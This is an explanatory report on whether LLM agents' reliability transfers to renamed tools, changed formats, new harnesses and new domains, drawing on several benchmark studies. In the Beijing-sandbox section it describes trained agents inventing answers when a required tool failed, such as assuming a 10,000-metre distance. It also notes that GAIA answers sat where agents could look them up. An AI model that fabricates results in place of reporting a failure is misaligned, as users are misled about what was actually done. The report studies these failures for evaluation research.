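# How well the reliability of language-model agents carries over to unfamiliar tools and environments

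## What it means for reliability to transfer, and how it is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a program or operates a screen, then uses the result to choose its next action. Businesses use such agents to write code, answer customers and process forms. Developers test agents beforehand on a fixed set of tasks in fixed software, but the software agents work with in actual use keeps changing. Companies rename the fields of their APIs (the interfaces programs use to call each other), redesign their websites and update their operating systems, and buyers connect agents to systems that the developer never saw. Reliability transfers if an agent that succeeds in the software it was tested on also succeeds in other software. This report covers ordinary changes like these and incidental faults such as timeouts, but not deliberate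 attacks on agents.

An agent that rebooks flights for an airline's customers does so with *tools*, which are functions it can call, such as one that looks up a reservation and one that changes it. The model receives each tool as text that gives its name, description and arguments. The *interface* is how the software appears to the agent, including names, formats, layout and buttons. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, including the tools, the reservation database and any website involved. The *harness* is the program that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together.

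In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models after renaming the airline's `flight_number` field to `flightNumber`. They also changed `reservation_id` to `reservationId`, switched departure times from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and wrapped each reply in an extra layer of formatting. Their code translated the new argument names back before running each call, so the reservation system behaved as before. A conventional program written for the old names would break, while a human clerk would hardly notice the changes. An agent should respond more like the clerk because it reads the names afresh in every run. But its training may have given it long practice with particular names, and only measurement can show how much it depends on them.

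Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents. Nobody can list all the web pages and tools an agent will encounter, and people disagree about whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. In practice, researchers instead count successes and compare the counts before and after a change.

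### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task, and the error rate is the share in which it doesn't. A good test checks the state of the world rather than the agent's own account. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may say "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) graded airline and retail agents this way, by comparing the final database with the correct one, whatever steps the agent took.

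Language models produce their output partly at random, so an agent can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service.

Over five runs, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth has the same 90% success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. Its owner can identify the task it fails and give it to a person. This doesn't work for the first agent, because it can fail on any task.

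Current models fall between these extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single runs and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Its failures were therefore spread very unevenly, with all of them falling on a little over half of the tasks. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of single runs. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% all 20 times.

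### What can change

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the changes an agent may face into four kinds: changes in user requests, in the tool set, in the observations the agent receives, and in the whole domain. They found that agents trained with a fixed set of tools lost accuracy under many of these changes.

A request changes when a customer writes colloquially, leaves something implicit, or obscures the point with irrelevant detail. Changes to the tool set can be more or less deep. Programmers may only rename a tool, or they may change what it does under the same name, so that a tool that multiplied by 0.5 now multiplies by 0.1. They may also rearrange the tools, so that one new tool replaces a chain of old ones, or tool A needs the output of tool B when B used to need A's.

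Observations change when a tool replies with a plain-text log instead of structured data, returns an error, or returns nothing and gives no warning. The last case is one form of *silent failure*, a wrong, empty or outdated result with no error message. In a change of domain, requests, tools and observations all change at once, but the logic of the task stays the same. For example, Lv and colleagues moved an agent from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, where it still had to search, select and confirm.

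Only changes in tools, observations or domain produce unfamiliar tools or environments. When an airline customer phrases a request oddly, the airline's systems stay the same, so a study of rephrased requests doesn't measure how well reliability transfers to unfamiliar tools or environments. Several benchmarks blur this distinction by averaging over all kinds of change and publishing one score.

An agent's observations enter its history and influence every later decision. If it misreads one reply early on, it may spend the rest of the run rebooking the wrong passenger. When a program labels photographs, by contrast, an error on one photograph doesn't affect the others.

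### Three study designs

The most controlled studies keep the task the same and change the interface. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of the available actions in 16 environments, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols. They kept the tasks, the effects of the actions and a full description of each action. A deliberate change that leaves the task solvable is called a *perturbation*. If an agent's score falls under a perturbation like this one, the interface must be the cause. This design cannot show how the agent would perform in software that differs in more than its action names.

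Using the same tasks on both sides also cuts down noise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a measured success rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, ρ the agent's chance of success on a given task, and τ² the variance of ρ across tasks. More runs per task shrink only the part divided by N. Suppose an agent always completes 80% of all possible tasks and never completes the others. A test with 25 randomly chosen tasks then has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and repeating the test on those tasks does not reduce it. Success rates on two different sets of 25 tasks could easily differ by ten points with no change in reliability. Testing the old and new interfaces on the same 25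 tasks cancels out most of the variation between tasks. Chance variation between runs remains, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often measure success rates from a single run.

Other researchers test agents in a *held-out environment*, one that they keep out of training. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small models by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) in one of five environments and tested them in the other four. Such a test comes closer to what a buyer wants to know, because a new environment differs from the old one in many ways at once. For the same reason, the test cannot show which difference caused a drop in performance.

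Raw scores badly overstate transfer in this design because they include what the model could already do before training. After training on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the larger model scored 86.50 there and 79.21 on BabyAI, a grid world it had not trained on. Before any of this training, it scored 28.59 on WebShop and 67.00 on BabyAI. Training therefore added about 58 points on WebShop and 12 on BabyAI.

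The easiest way to measure transfer is to compare an agent's scores on two benchmarks, or on two parts of one. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, 14 models averaged 58.81% in retail and 33.18% in car insurance. The researchers suggest that models may be more familiar with standardized commerce. That may well explain the gap, but the agent in the insurance tasks also had to follow a policy document of 2,471 words, compared with 945 in retail, and longer rules could lower scores by themselves.

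Such comparisons are more informative when two agents change rank between domains. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.4 in retail, 80.71% to 76.33%, but lost to it in hotel and travel bookings, 49.95% to 68.12%. If bookings were harder by the same amount for both models, the order would not have reversed. Something about bookings therefore suits GPT-5.4 better, but we can't tell from the scores whether it is familiarity.

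### When the new environment is simply harder

The insurance example shows the main difficulty in all this research. An agent may score lower in a new environment because the environment is unfamiliar to it, or because the tasks there are hard for anyone. Studies that alter the interface have the same problem. *TimeWarp* (2026) presents agents with websites in the styles of successive periods of the web, with features that would slow a person down too. Its early encyclopedia pages have no table of contents and a search box that accepts only exact matches, and some of its modern pages hide the search box behind an icon and add pop-up advertisements.

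One control is to test people on both versions. Researchers in image recognition adopted it when they built new test sets for old benchmarks and had to rule out that the new pictures were just harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), nine people labeled the pictures from one benchmark that were hardest for models. Four did better on the old set and five on the new, and the average difference was 0.8 percentage points. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) built on this idea, arguing that an ideal model should show no substantial gap between the two sets if careful human review leaves only correctly labeled pictures in both. Human scores suit websites and desktop programs, which people also use. They help less with a renamed field in an API, because few people do their work by composing API calls.

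The other control uses models that never trained on the old interface. If they do equally well with the old and new names, the new names are not harder in themselves. Gu and colleagues tested several models before and after training them on recorded runs. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 46 on a set of simulated household tasks with the original action names, and 47 and 52 with the two sets of new names. This is good evidence that the new names were not harder for those tasks. On WebShop, however, GPT-5-mini, which the researchers had not trained either, fell from 36.2 to 34.2 with one set of new names and to 1.25 with the other. The control therefore has to be run in each environment, preferably with more than one model because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, one agent may often succeed at a task on which another often fails.

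Even with both controls, outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model encountered a given tool in training, because developers do not publish their training data. GPT-5-mini counts as untrained in the comparison above because the researchers did not train it on WebShop, but OpenAI may have, since WebShop had been public since 2022. Even in the study by Xi and colleagues, BabyAI was absent only from the final stage of training, and the underlying model's earlier training data may have included text about it. Researchers infer that a tool is unfamiliar from its age or obscurity, or from having invented it themselves. Inventing the tool is the safest basis, though an invented airline API will still resemble many real ones.

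### Expressing the loss as a number

Write C for the success rate before the change and P for the success rate after it. Most studies report one of two figures:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{C-P}{C}\qquad\qquad\text{robustness ratio}=\min\left(\frac{P}{C},\,1\right)$$

If performance falls, the two add up to 1. Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which prevents a lucky improvement from counting as extra robustness. But the cap can also make a group of agents that the change did not affect seem to have lost a little performance. For example, if chance pushes one measured ratio to 0.95 and another to 1.05, the capped values average 0.975.

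For example, Claude Opus 5's score on a set of professional tasks in *AgentPerturb* fell from 81.0% to 68.2%, or 12.8 points, when Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered its requests, instructions, context or tool descriptions. Dividing the 12.8-point drop by the original score gives a relative drop of 15.8%, and dividing the new score by the original gives a robustness ratio of 0.84. The error rate rose from 19.0% to 31.8%, which is about 1.7 times as high.

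Xu and colleagues divide the drop in score by the original score because a weak agent's score has less room to fall, which would otherwise make the agent look robust. This is sensible for comparing models, but it can misrepresent how much a change increases errors. If one agent falls from 20% to 10% and another from 90% to 80%, their relative drops are 50% and 11%. Yet the weak agent's errors rise by only an eighth, from 80% to 90%, while the strong agent's errors double. A fall from 99% to 98% also doubles errors, but the relative drop is only 1%.

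Whoever relies on an agent has to deal with its errors. At the first pair of rates in the worked example, an airline that hands over 1,000 rebookings has 190 failures to find and correct before the change and 318 after it. If it hired just enough staff to handle 190, it now needs two-thirds more, which it could not have worked out from a "15.8% drop" alone. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but still be unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

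## The case that agents learn the interface they were trained on

On a pessimistic reading of the evidence, an agent that does well in the software it trained on has learned both how to do the task and what that software calls its functions. Only the first helps it in other software. Developers usually test agents in the same software, so the score doesn't separate the two. They can't tell how much the agent relies on the names until a supplier changes them.

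The argument starts with *trajectory fine-tuning*, which developers use to train many agents. They record a strong model's runs, or trajectories, on a set of tasks, then train a second model to reproduce those runs word for word, often after discarding the failed ones. If every recorded shopping run selects a product by writing "click", the training rewards the second model for writing "click" at that point, whether it uses the description of the action or only remembers the word. Remembering is easier, and it always gives the right word within the recorded runs.

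Agents could have some understanding of their tools and still depend on the names they saw in training. If nothing in training discourages that dependence, some of it is likely, and a benchmark that uses the same names won't reveal it.

### Renaming the actions

Gu and colleagues designed their renaming test, PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), to separate the two kinds of learning. A small program between the agent and the environment rewrites the action names in the agent's instructions and in everything the agent reads later. When the agent uses a new name, the program translates it back before passing the call on, so the environment itself is unchanged.

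Each agent attempts the tasks with the original action names, with synonyms ("navigate to" for "go to") and with symbols such as z1 and z2, and always has the descriptions. Several reviewers checked that each synonym made the action neither clearer nor vaguer. Once the names have been changed, an agent that uses an old one gets an error. Otherwise, it could keep using the names it remembers without performing any worse.

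The 16 environments come from two existing collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. For AgentBench, the researchers tested models that others had already released. One was AgentLM, a family made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on recorded AgentBench runs. On the simulated shop WebShop, AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The synonym version changed only "search" to "query" and "click" to "select".

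AgentGym gives a cleaner comparison, because there Gu and colleagues trained four models themselves and tested each one before and after. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks:

| | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 49 | 45 |
| After training | 55 | 44 | 36 |

With the original names, as in an ordinary benchmark, the model scored 4.5 points higher after training. With new names, it scored lower after training than before, by 5 points with synonyms and 9 with symbols. With 200 tasks, the standard error of a single score near 50% is about 3.5 points, so none of these gaps means much alone. But all four trained models lost between 14 and 24 points on ALFWorld when the names changed, averaged over the two sets of new names. Before training, the same models' scores changed by at most 3.5 points in either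 direction.

In SciWorld, where agents carry out elementary science experiments, Qwen3-8B gained 26 points from training when tested with the names it had trained on, 12 with synonyms and 9 with symbols. More than half of the improvement on the original benchmark therefore depended on those names.

### Calling actions that no longer exist

The recorded failures look like habit. One agent, shopping for a men's dress shirt, wrote "click" after that action had been renamed "press". The environment returned "Invalid Action: click. Use press instead." The agent wrote "click" again. In SciWorld, the trained Qwen3-14B used old action names 3.9 times per task when the new names were synonyms and 5.3 times when they were symbols. It had almost never done this before training. The smaller Gemma3-4B did it 13 to 14 times per task after training.

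To measure the habit directly, Gu and colleagues also offered agents both names for every action and let them choose. Their metric, Interface Reliance, compares how often an agent picks each one:

$$\mathrm{IR}=\left(r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_K\right)^{1/K},\qquad r_k=\frac{a_k+\alpha}{b_k+\alpha}$$

K is the number of tasks, and r is the ratio for a single task, in which the agent uses original names a times and synonyms b times. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent picks the original name about three times as often as the synonym. The researchers ran every test twice, once with the original names listed first and once with the synonyms listed first, in case agents favor whatever they read first.

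Multiplying the ratios instead of adding them keeps a few long tasks from dominating. Suppose an agent uses the original name 20 times in one task and the synonym once in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, which reflects almost only the first task, while Interface Reliance is 3.2.

Interface Reliance measures which of two working names an agent prefers, with 1 meaning no preference. In SciWorld, training raised it from 0.79 to 3.94 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B. But the metric misses the largest performance drop in the study, that of AgentLM on WebShop, where Interface Reliance is 1.00. One possible reason is that a task in which the agent uses neither name also counts as a ratio of 1. A more basic one is that an agent with no preference between two working names may still fail when one of them stops working. On ALFWorld, the trained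 Qwen3-14B scored only 1.13, although it lost 11 and 19 points when the old names disappeared.

### Results that do not fit

GPT-5-mini's results complicate the pessimistic view. Its WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with symbols, although nobody in this study had trained it on recorded runs, so AgentLM's score of 3.1 with symbols is weak evidence by itself. The synonym scores are better evidence, because GPT-5-mini kept 34.2 of its 36.2 points while AgentLM-14B kept 4.4 of its 61.2. But in AgentGym's version of the shop, GPT-5-mini fell from 21.9 to about 7 under both sets of new names, so something other than imitating these runs can evidently make an agent fragile.

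AgentFLAN, another model trained on AgentBench runs, lost much less than AgentLM in several environments. Its database score went from 28.3 to 29.3 with synonyms and 26.3 with symbols, and its operating-system and web-browsing scores rose slightly. Its developers aimed to separate learning formats from learning to reason, which may explain the smaller losses. Gu and colleagues call this a correlation because they did not test the parts of AgentFLAN's training recipe separately. On WebShop, its score still fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and 0 with symbols, and its operating-system score started at 6.3, so it had little room to fall.

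The most instructive exception is WebShop. After training on AgentGym's recorded runs, Qwen3-14B's score there rose from 9.6 to 88.9. With the new names it still scored 84.0 and 81.8, keeping more than nine-tenths of the gain. Imitation can therefore teach shopping skills that carry over, even in the environment where AgentLM's score dropped sharply. The Qwen models were trained on 3,930 recorded WebShop runs and AgentLM on 351, but the number of runs may not fully explain the difference because the underlying models also differ.

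Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn what actions mean when they have many runs and few actions to learn, and otherwise rely on the actions' names. SciWorld, with 26 actions, fits this well, but AgentBench's knowledge-graph tasks don't. AgentLM-14B had to learn seven actions from 324 runs in those tasks, which should have been harder than learning WebShop's two actions from 351. Yet it lost an average of 5 points on the knowledge-graph tasks, compared with 57 on WebShop.

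Longer training doesn't reliably help either. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the recorded runs for eight passes. On database tasks, its scores with new names first fell and later recovered, but on SciWorld the gap remained to the end.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning in one sandbox

PIPE compares models trained to imitate recorded runs with models that were not, so it leaves open whether a different kind of training would produce more robust agents. To find out, Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in two ways on 6,050 tasks and tested it on 880 others. The tasks concern places in Beijing. One task might be to find the distance between a pair of coordinates and a named place. Each takes one to six steps to solve, and the agent has 12 tools for looking up things like phone numbers, locations and ticket prices. The researchers replaced names and phone numbers with random strings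 so that the model could not answer from memory.

One copy of the model learned by imitating correct runs. The other learned by reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for a correct format. Both were then tested on four tiers of changes. The first covers changed wording and tool names, the second unexpected replies from tools, the third changed rules and dependencies between tools, and the fourth impossible tasks and a new domain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the altered tools where a test altered one tool at a time.

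| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tool renamed with synonyms | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Tool renamed with a random code | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Old name kept, but for another purpose | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error message names a replacement tool | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
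| Price rule changed | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Order of tools reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical domain | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

In most of these tests, only one tool changed, and tasks that didn't need it stayed as easy as before. The averages therefore understate the effect on tasks that did.

The imitating agent did worse than the other agent on every row, sometimes after trivial changes. Renaming `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` lowered its score by 15 points and the other agent's by less than one. But inserting "the" into the name of the distance tool hurt neither agent's score.

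The price rule shows that an agent can read a change correctly and still fail to act on it. The tool returned a fraction of the full ticket price, and that fraction was changed to a tenth. In one run, the imitating agent stated the new multiplier correctly but then wrote that 18.8 divided by 0.1 is 94. The right answer is 188. Dividing by 0.2, one of the multipliers from its training, gives 94.

The gap was widest for redirection, where a tool reports that it is unavailable and names its replacement. Lv and colleagues scored how readily agents abandoned the failing call, with 1 for abandoning it at once and values near 0 for repeated attempts. On the three tools tested, the untrained model scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.72. After imitation it scored 0.12, 0.32 and 0.19, having lost an ability it already had, and after reinforcement learning it scored 0.99 or better on all three. Lv and colleagues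 plausibly suggest that the model learns to carry on regardless because every reply in clean recorded runs confirms the plan.

With random codes, however, the relative drop was 24% for the untrained model, 21% after imitation and 6% after reinforcement learning. So this model already relied on meaningful names before training. Imitation changed that reliance little, and reinforcement learning reduced it. Lv and colleagues also write that robustness declines as training continues, but their detailed results are mixed. Between 200 and 800 training steps, the share of accuracy that the imitation-trained agent kept with random codes rose from 68% to 73% on one tool and from 64% to 83% on another, but fell from 90% to 81% on the third.

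Reinforcement learning also had weaknesses. When a tool silently returned nothing, both agents lost between 27 and 29 points. When the researchers reversed the order in which tools depend on each other, both lost more than 40 points, often because they assumed the old order even though the documentation gave the new one. This result can also be read as support for the pessimistic view, since an agent that has memorized a sequence of tools has also learned its training environment.

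The agents did even worse on impossible tasks. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the imitating agent refused to answer 0.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the untrained model. Instead, it tended to invent an answer as if the call had worked. The other agent usually noticed the failure but often answered anyway. In one run, it observed that the distance tool was unavailable and proposed assuming a distance of 10,000 meters. Every question in its training had an answer, and the training did not penalize guessing.

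The sandbox's invented replies could have caused these results, so Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from the mapping company Amap and retrained both agents. The same pattern appeared, including trouble with empty replies and almost no refusals after imitation training, which makes the invented replies an unlikely cause. However, the check covered only one of the 12 tools, and the researchers still introduced the changes on purpose.

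### Putting the changes into the training data

If clean recordings are the problem, messier ones should help. Lv and colleagues' remedy, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, replaces 30% of the recorded runs with altered copies. Some copies contain an unexpected reply followed by the right reaction to it, some end in an unrecoverable error and a refusal, and the rest have reworded tool names and descriptions. A program generates the alterations without access to the specific variations used in the tests.

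The refusal rate on impossible tasks rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. In the test where a familiar name has a new purpose, the relative drop shrank from 50.4% to 4.1%, so the agent was not refusing everything. Lv and colleagues also report large improvements for redirected tools and reversed dependencies, but the size of these improvements is less certain because their summary and detailed results differ on how bad those two problems were initially.

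When used separately, each ingredient worked mainly on the kind of change it contained. Training on reworded names alone left refusals at 2.1%, and training on refusals alone still left a drop of 38.9% in the test with the familiar name. This counts against the idea that a little variety in training makes an agent adaptable in general.

The remedy also changes how to read the contest between imitation and reinforcement learning. An agent in reinforcement learning makes mistakes and sees error messages during training, while clean recordings contain neither. Once the recordings included errors and new names, imitation recovered much of the lost ground. Research on reasoning points the same way. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to a 2025 study of synthetic tasks, and notes that the experiments behind it differ considerably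 in their conditions. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is the technical name for training by imitation.)

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of imitation's apparent failure to generalize came from fixed instruction templates. With varied instructions and worked-out reasoning in the training data, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that imitation generalized as well as reinforcement learning when it was given as many sample solutions as reinforcement learning gets to try, and that drawing those solutions from a careful mix of sources improved its generalization further. These experiments varied instructions and problems instead of tools, so they support the point about agents only by analogy. Still, training data in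 which the interface never changes is a more likely cause of agents' failures on unfamiliar interfaces than the choice of training method.

### From small models to large ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, some of them built on Llama 2, which was released in 2023. The training was also crude. Qwen3-14B solved every maze in one AgentGym environment before Gu and colleagues trained it, but only 32% afterwards, even with the same names it had trained on. A developer of a commercial model would notice and fix damage like that, so the 19 points this model lost on ALFWorld are not a good reason to expect a similar loss from a frontier model.

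Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to fix the problem, at least between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the two sets of new names, AgentLM lost 53 points on WebShop with 7 billion parameters, 57 with 14 billion and 49 with 70 billion.

Training on many environments may not prevent these habits if each environment's interface stays the same. Gu and colleagues trained their models on recordings from all ten AgentGym environments, but the names in each environment never changed, and the models still formed habits tied to them. Similarly, a coding model could train on a hundred thousand projects and still encounter only one way of editing a file if it used the same harness for all of them.

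The KwaiKAT Team, which built over 100,000 coding environments in 12 programming languages, describes this risk in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). According to the team, a model that trains in a single harness often learns to solve tasks "under that particular harness's interface conventions". It gets used to one format for calling tools, and its calls fail more often when the format changes. It also comes to depend on how the harness orders the history and when the harness prompts it to reflect or stop. The team therefore randomizes tool names, arguments and output formats, and trains through several harnesses. A developer's account of its own training is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but this team trains by reinforcement learning and on far more environments than any study above, and it found the problem serious enough to redesign its training.

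Controlled studies of reinforcement learning with harnesses have so far used only small models, and their results are hard to interpret. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter coding model that trained while a second model kept revising its tools. Removing the revised tools after training lowered its performance by up to 7.7 percentage points. The model may have become dependent on them, or they may be good tools that would help any model. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested six variants of Qwen3-8B in four harnesses. On average, the variants solved 2.1% of tasks in the worst harness and 9.3% in the best, a gap many times larger than any gain from training. The variant that had received no such training also showed the gap, so most of it probably reflects the harnesses themselves.

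For large general models, the view supports a narrower prediction. They should depend only slightly on the training interface for functions they have seen under many names, such as reading a file or searching a database, and more where one product dominated the training, such as a developer's own harness or a single version of a website. Near-ceiling scores by frontier models on renamed tools would count against a general weakness, but would not rule out weaknesses tied to particular products or versions. The view is strongest for companies that fine-tune a capable model on recorded runs from their own software. Those recordings show one interface, mostly working as it should, and the companies' tests usually use the same one.

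## The case that capable general models carry their reliability with them

Most of the failures described so far came from models that researchers had trained further on a fixed interface. An optimistic reading is that the extra training caused these failures, and that a capable model without it will handle unfamiliar tools about as well as familiar ones. The renaming experiments offer some support, since models without the extra training scored about the same on household tasks after the actions were renamed.

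The argument starts from a general model's training data, which contains the same function under many names, such as `get_user` in one program and `fetchAccount` in another. Learning to work out what a function does from its description and arguments is more useful than memorizing any one name, because it helps with all of these programs. When the model later acts as an agent, it doesn't need to recognize a tool's name, because it still has the tool's description.

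Feedback clarifies much of what the descriptions leave unclear. A bad API call often returns an error message that identifies the missing or misspelled argument, and a screen shows whether a click opened the right menu. An agent that uses this feedback can recover from a wrong first guess in a step or two and still complete the task.

If the argument is right, a change of interface should reduce a capable model's reliability only a little, and a weaker model's by more. A capable model should even be able to operate a program written after its training ended, as long as the program comes with instructions. Its scores could still differ between programs, since some software is harder for anyone to use.

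### Failing calls and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. The agents attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require browsing the web, reading files or running code. Rabanser and colleagues left out the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. Their protocol called for five runs of each task.

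They then tested the agents under three further conditions: tool calls that failed at random, changed names and data formats, and requests that GPT-4o had reworded in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

The paper shows each model's robustness only in charts, but Princeton's dashboard for the project, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the numbers, averaged over the two benchmarks. The τ-bench column below is calculated from that average and the GAIA ratios on Princeton's *Benchmark* page. A robustness ratio of 1 means the agent's performance did not drop.

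| Average ratio of 15 models | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls fail | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Names and formats change | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Request reworded | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that robustness to faults and to format changes has largely reached its ceiling. With the two benchmarks combined, the median model has a ratio of 1.00 for faults and 0.96 for format changes. For reworded requests the median is 0.87, and the models range from 0.76 to 0.96.

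More capable models also had higher format ratios on average, as the optimistic view predicts. The seven models that completed more than 60% of the tasks averaged 0.98, and the other eight averaged 0.92. The lowest ratio was 0.82, for a model that completed 44% of the tasks. No model scored below 0.91 for formats on GAIA, so this model must have kept less than three-quarters of its successes on τ-bench.

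The GAIA results are weaker evidence about tools than they appear to be, because many of the format changes there affect the question itself. For example, "What is the population of Paris in 2024-01-15?" becomes a lowercase version with the date written out and "Please" and "Thank you" added. The researchers reserve noise in the tools' output for a severe setting, which they did not use for these results. On τ-bench, the agent did have to use renamed arguments and read reformatted replies, and the average ratio there is 0.92, hardly better than the 0.90 for reworded requests. The large gap between format changes and rewording therefore comes mainly from GAIA.

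The results vary across three models. The τ-bench rows come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

| Model and benchmark | Success rate, nothing changed | Faults | Formats | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
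| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Claude 3 Haiku has some of the best ratios in the table, but it fails four out of five airline tasks. Its ratios mean only that the changes did not make its poor performance much worse.

GPT-5.5's format ratio on τ-bench corresponds to a fall in success rate from 79.5% to 73.1%. That is nearly a third more errors, but it is equivalent to fewer than two of the 26 tasks and could be due to chance. The 79.5% rate equals 62 of 78 runs, which suggests three runs per task here instead of five. If both conditions had three runs per task, the variation between GPT-5.5's repeated runs gives the difference a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

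Averaging over 15 models reduces this noise, but the cap at 1 still exaggerates losses a little, so the true average loss on τ-bench is probably somewhat below 8%. The loss may be close to zero for the strongest models, but 26 tasks are too few to tell.

### How hard the test was

Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but few of those faults reached the agent. In the published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault first retries the call itself, up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a failure only if all three retries fail:

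$$0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3=0.021$$

So the agent saw about 2% of its calls fail. An agent that made ten calls would see no fault in about four runs out of five. Faults this rare can't easily explain even GPT-5.2's low score on GAIA. If its runs took about 23 calls each, it would have had to fail every run in which it saw a fault to score that low.

Ninety percent of the faults were also easy to recognize, such as timeouts or server errors. Only 2% of the faults were empty replies, which affected roughly one call in 2,400. Empty replies badly hurt the small trained agents in the Beijing sandbox, and the Princeton test can't show whether larger models would handle them better. The Princeton test supports the claim that agents cope with occasional, clearly labeled failures.

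The format changes were mild too. The study did not use the severe setting, which would have shortened `flight_number` to `flt_no`, replaced "basic_economy" with "Y", and flattened nested data. Rabanser and colleagues say they also did not test schema migrations (reorganizations of a database's structure), changes of API version or shifting document layouts. A new API version may split one call into two or make an optional argument compulsory. Recognizing an old field under a new name is not enough to handle such changes, but the view predicts that a capable agent will manage if the documentation is accurate.

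They also used one harness per benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results.

After an audit, the researchers addressed another possible distortion before the final version of the study. Agents on GAIA could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory and in online copies of the benchmark. Looking up the answers would make an agent seem robust, because it would have little need to cope with changed tools. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common online copies.

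### Why rewording hurts more on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models tolerate technical failures but stumble over rephrased questions. This pattern is also hard to reconcile with the optimistic view, because an agent that works from meaning should handle a reworded request as well as it handles a renamed field.

They suggest that the task's structure explains the difference between the benchmarks. An airline agent has few valid actions, so a slightly different reading of a request still leads to the same few calls. On GAIA, a different reading may lead the agent to begin a different web search and move further from the answer with every step. If so, the small set of actions may also help agents cope with renamed fields in the airline's system. Renaming fields could do more harm in an open-ended environment, but the GAIA format changes did not really test this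 because they largely affected the question.

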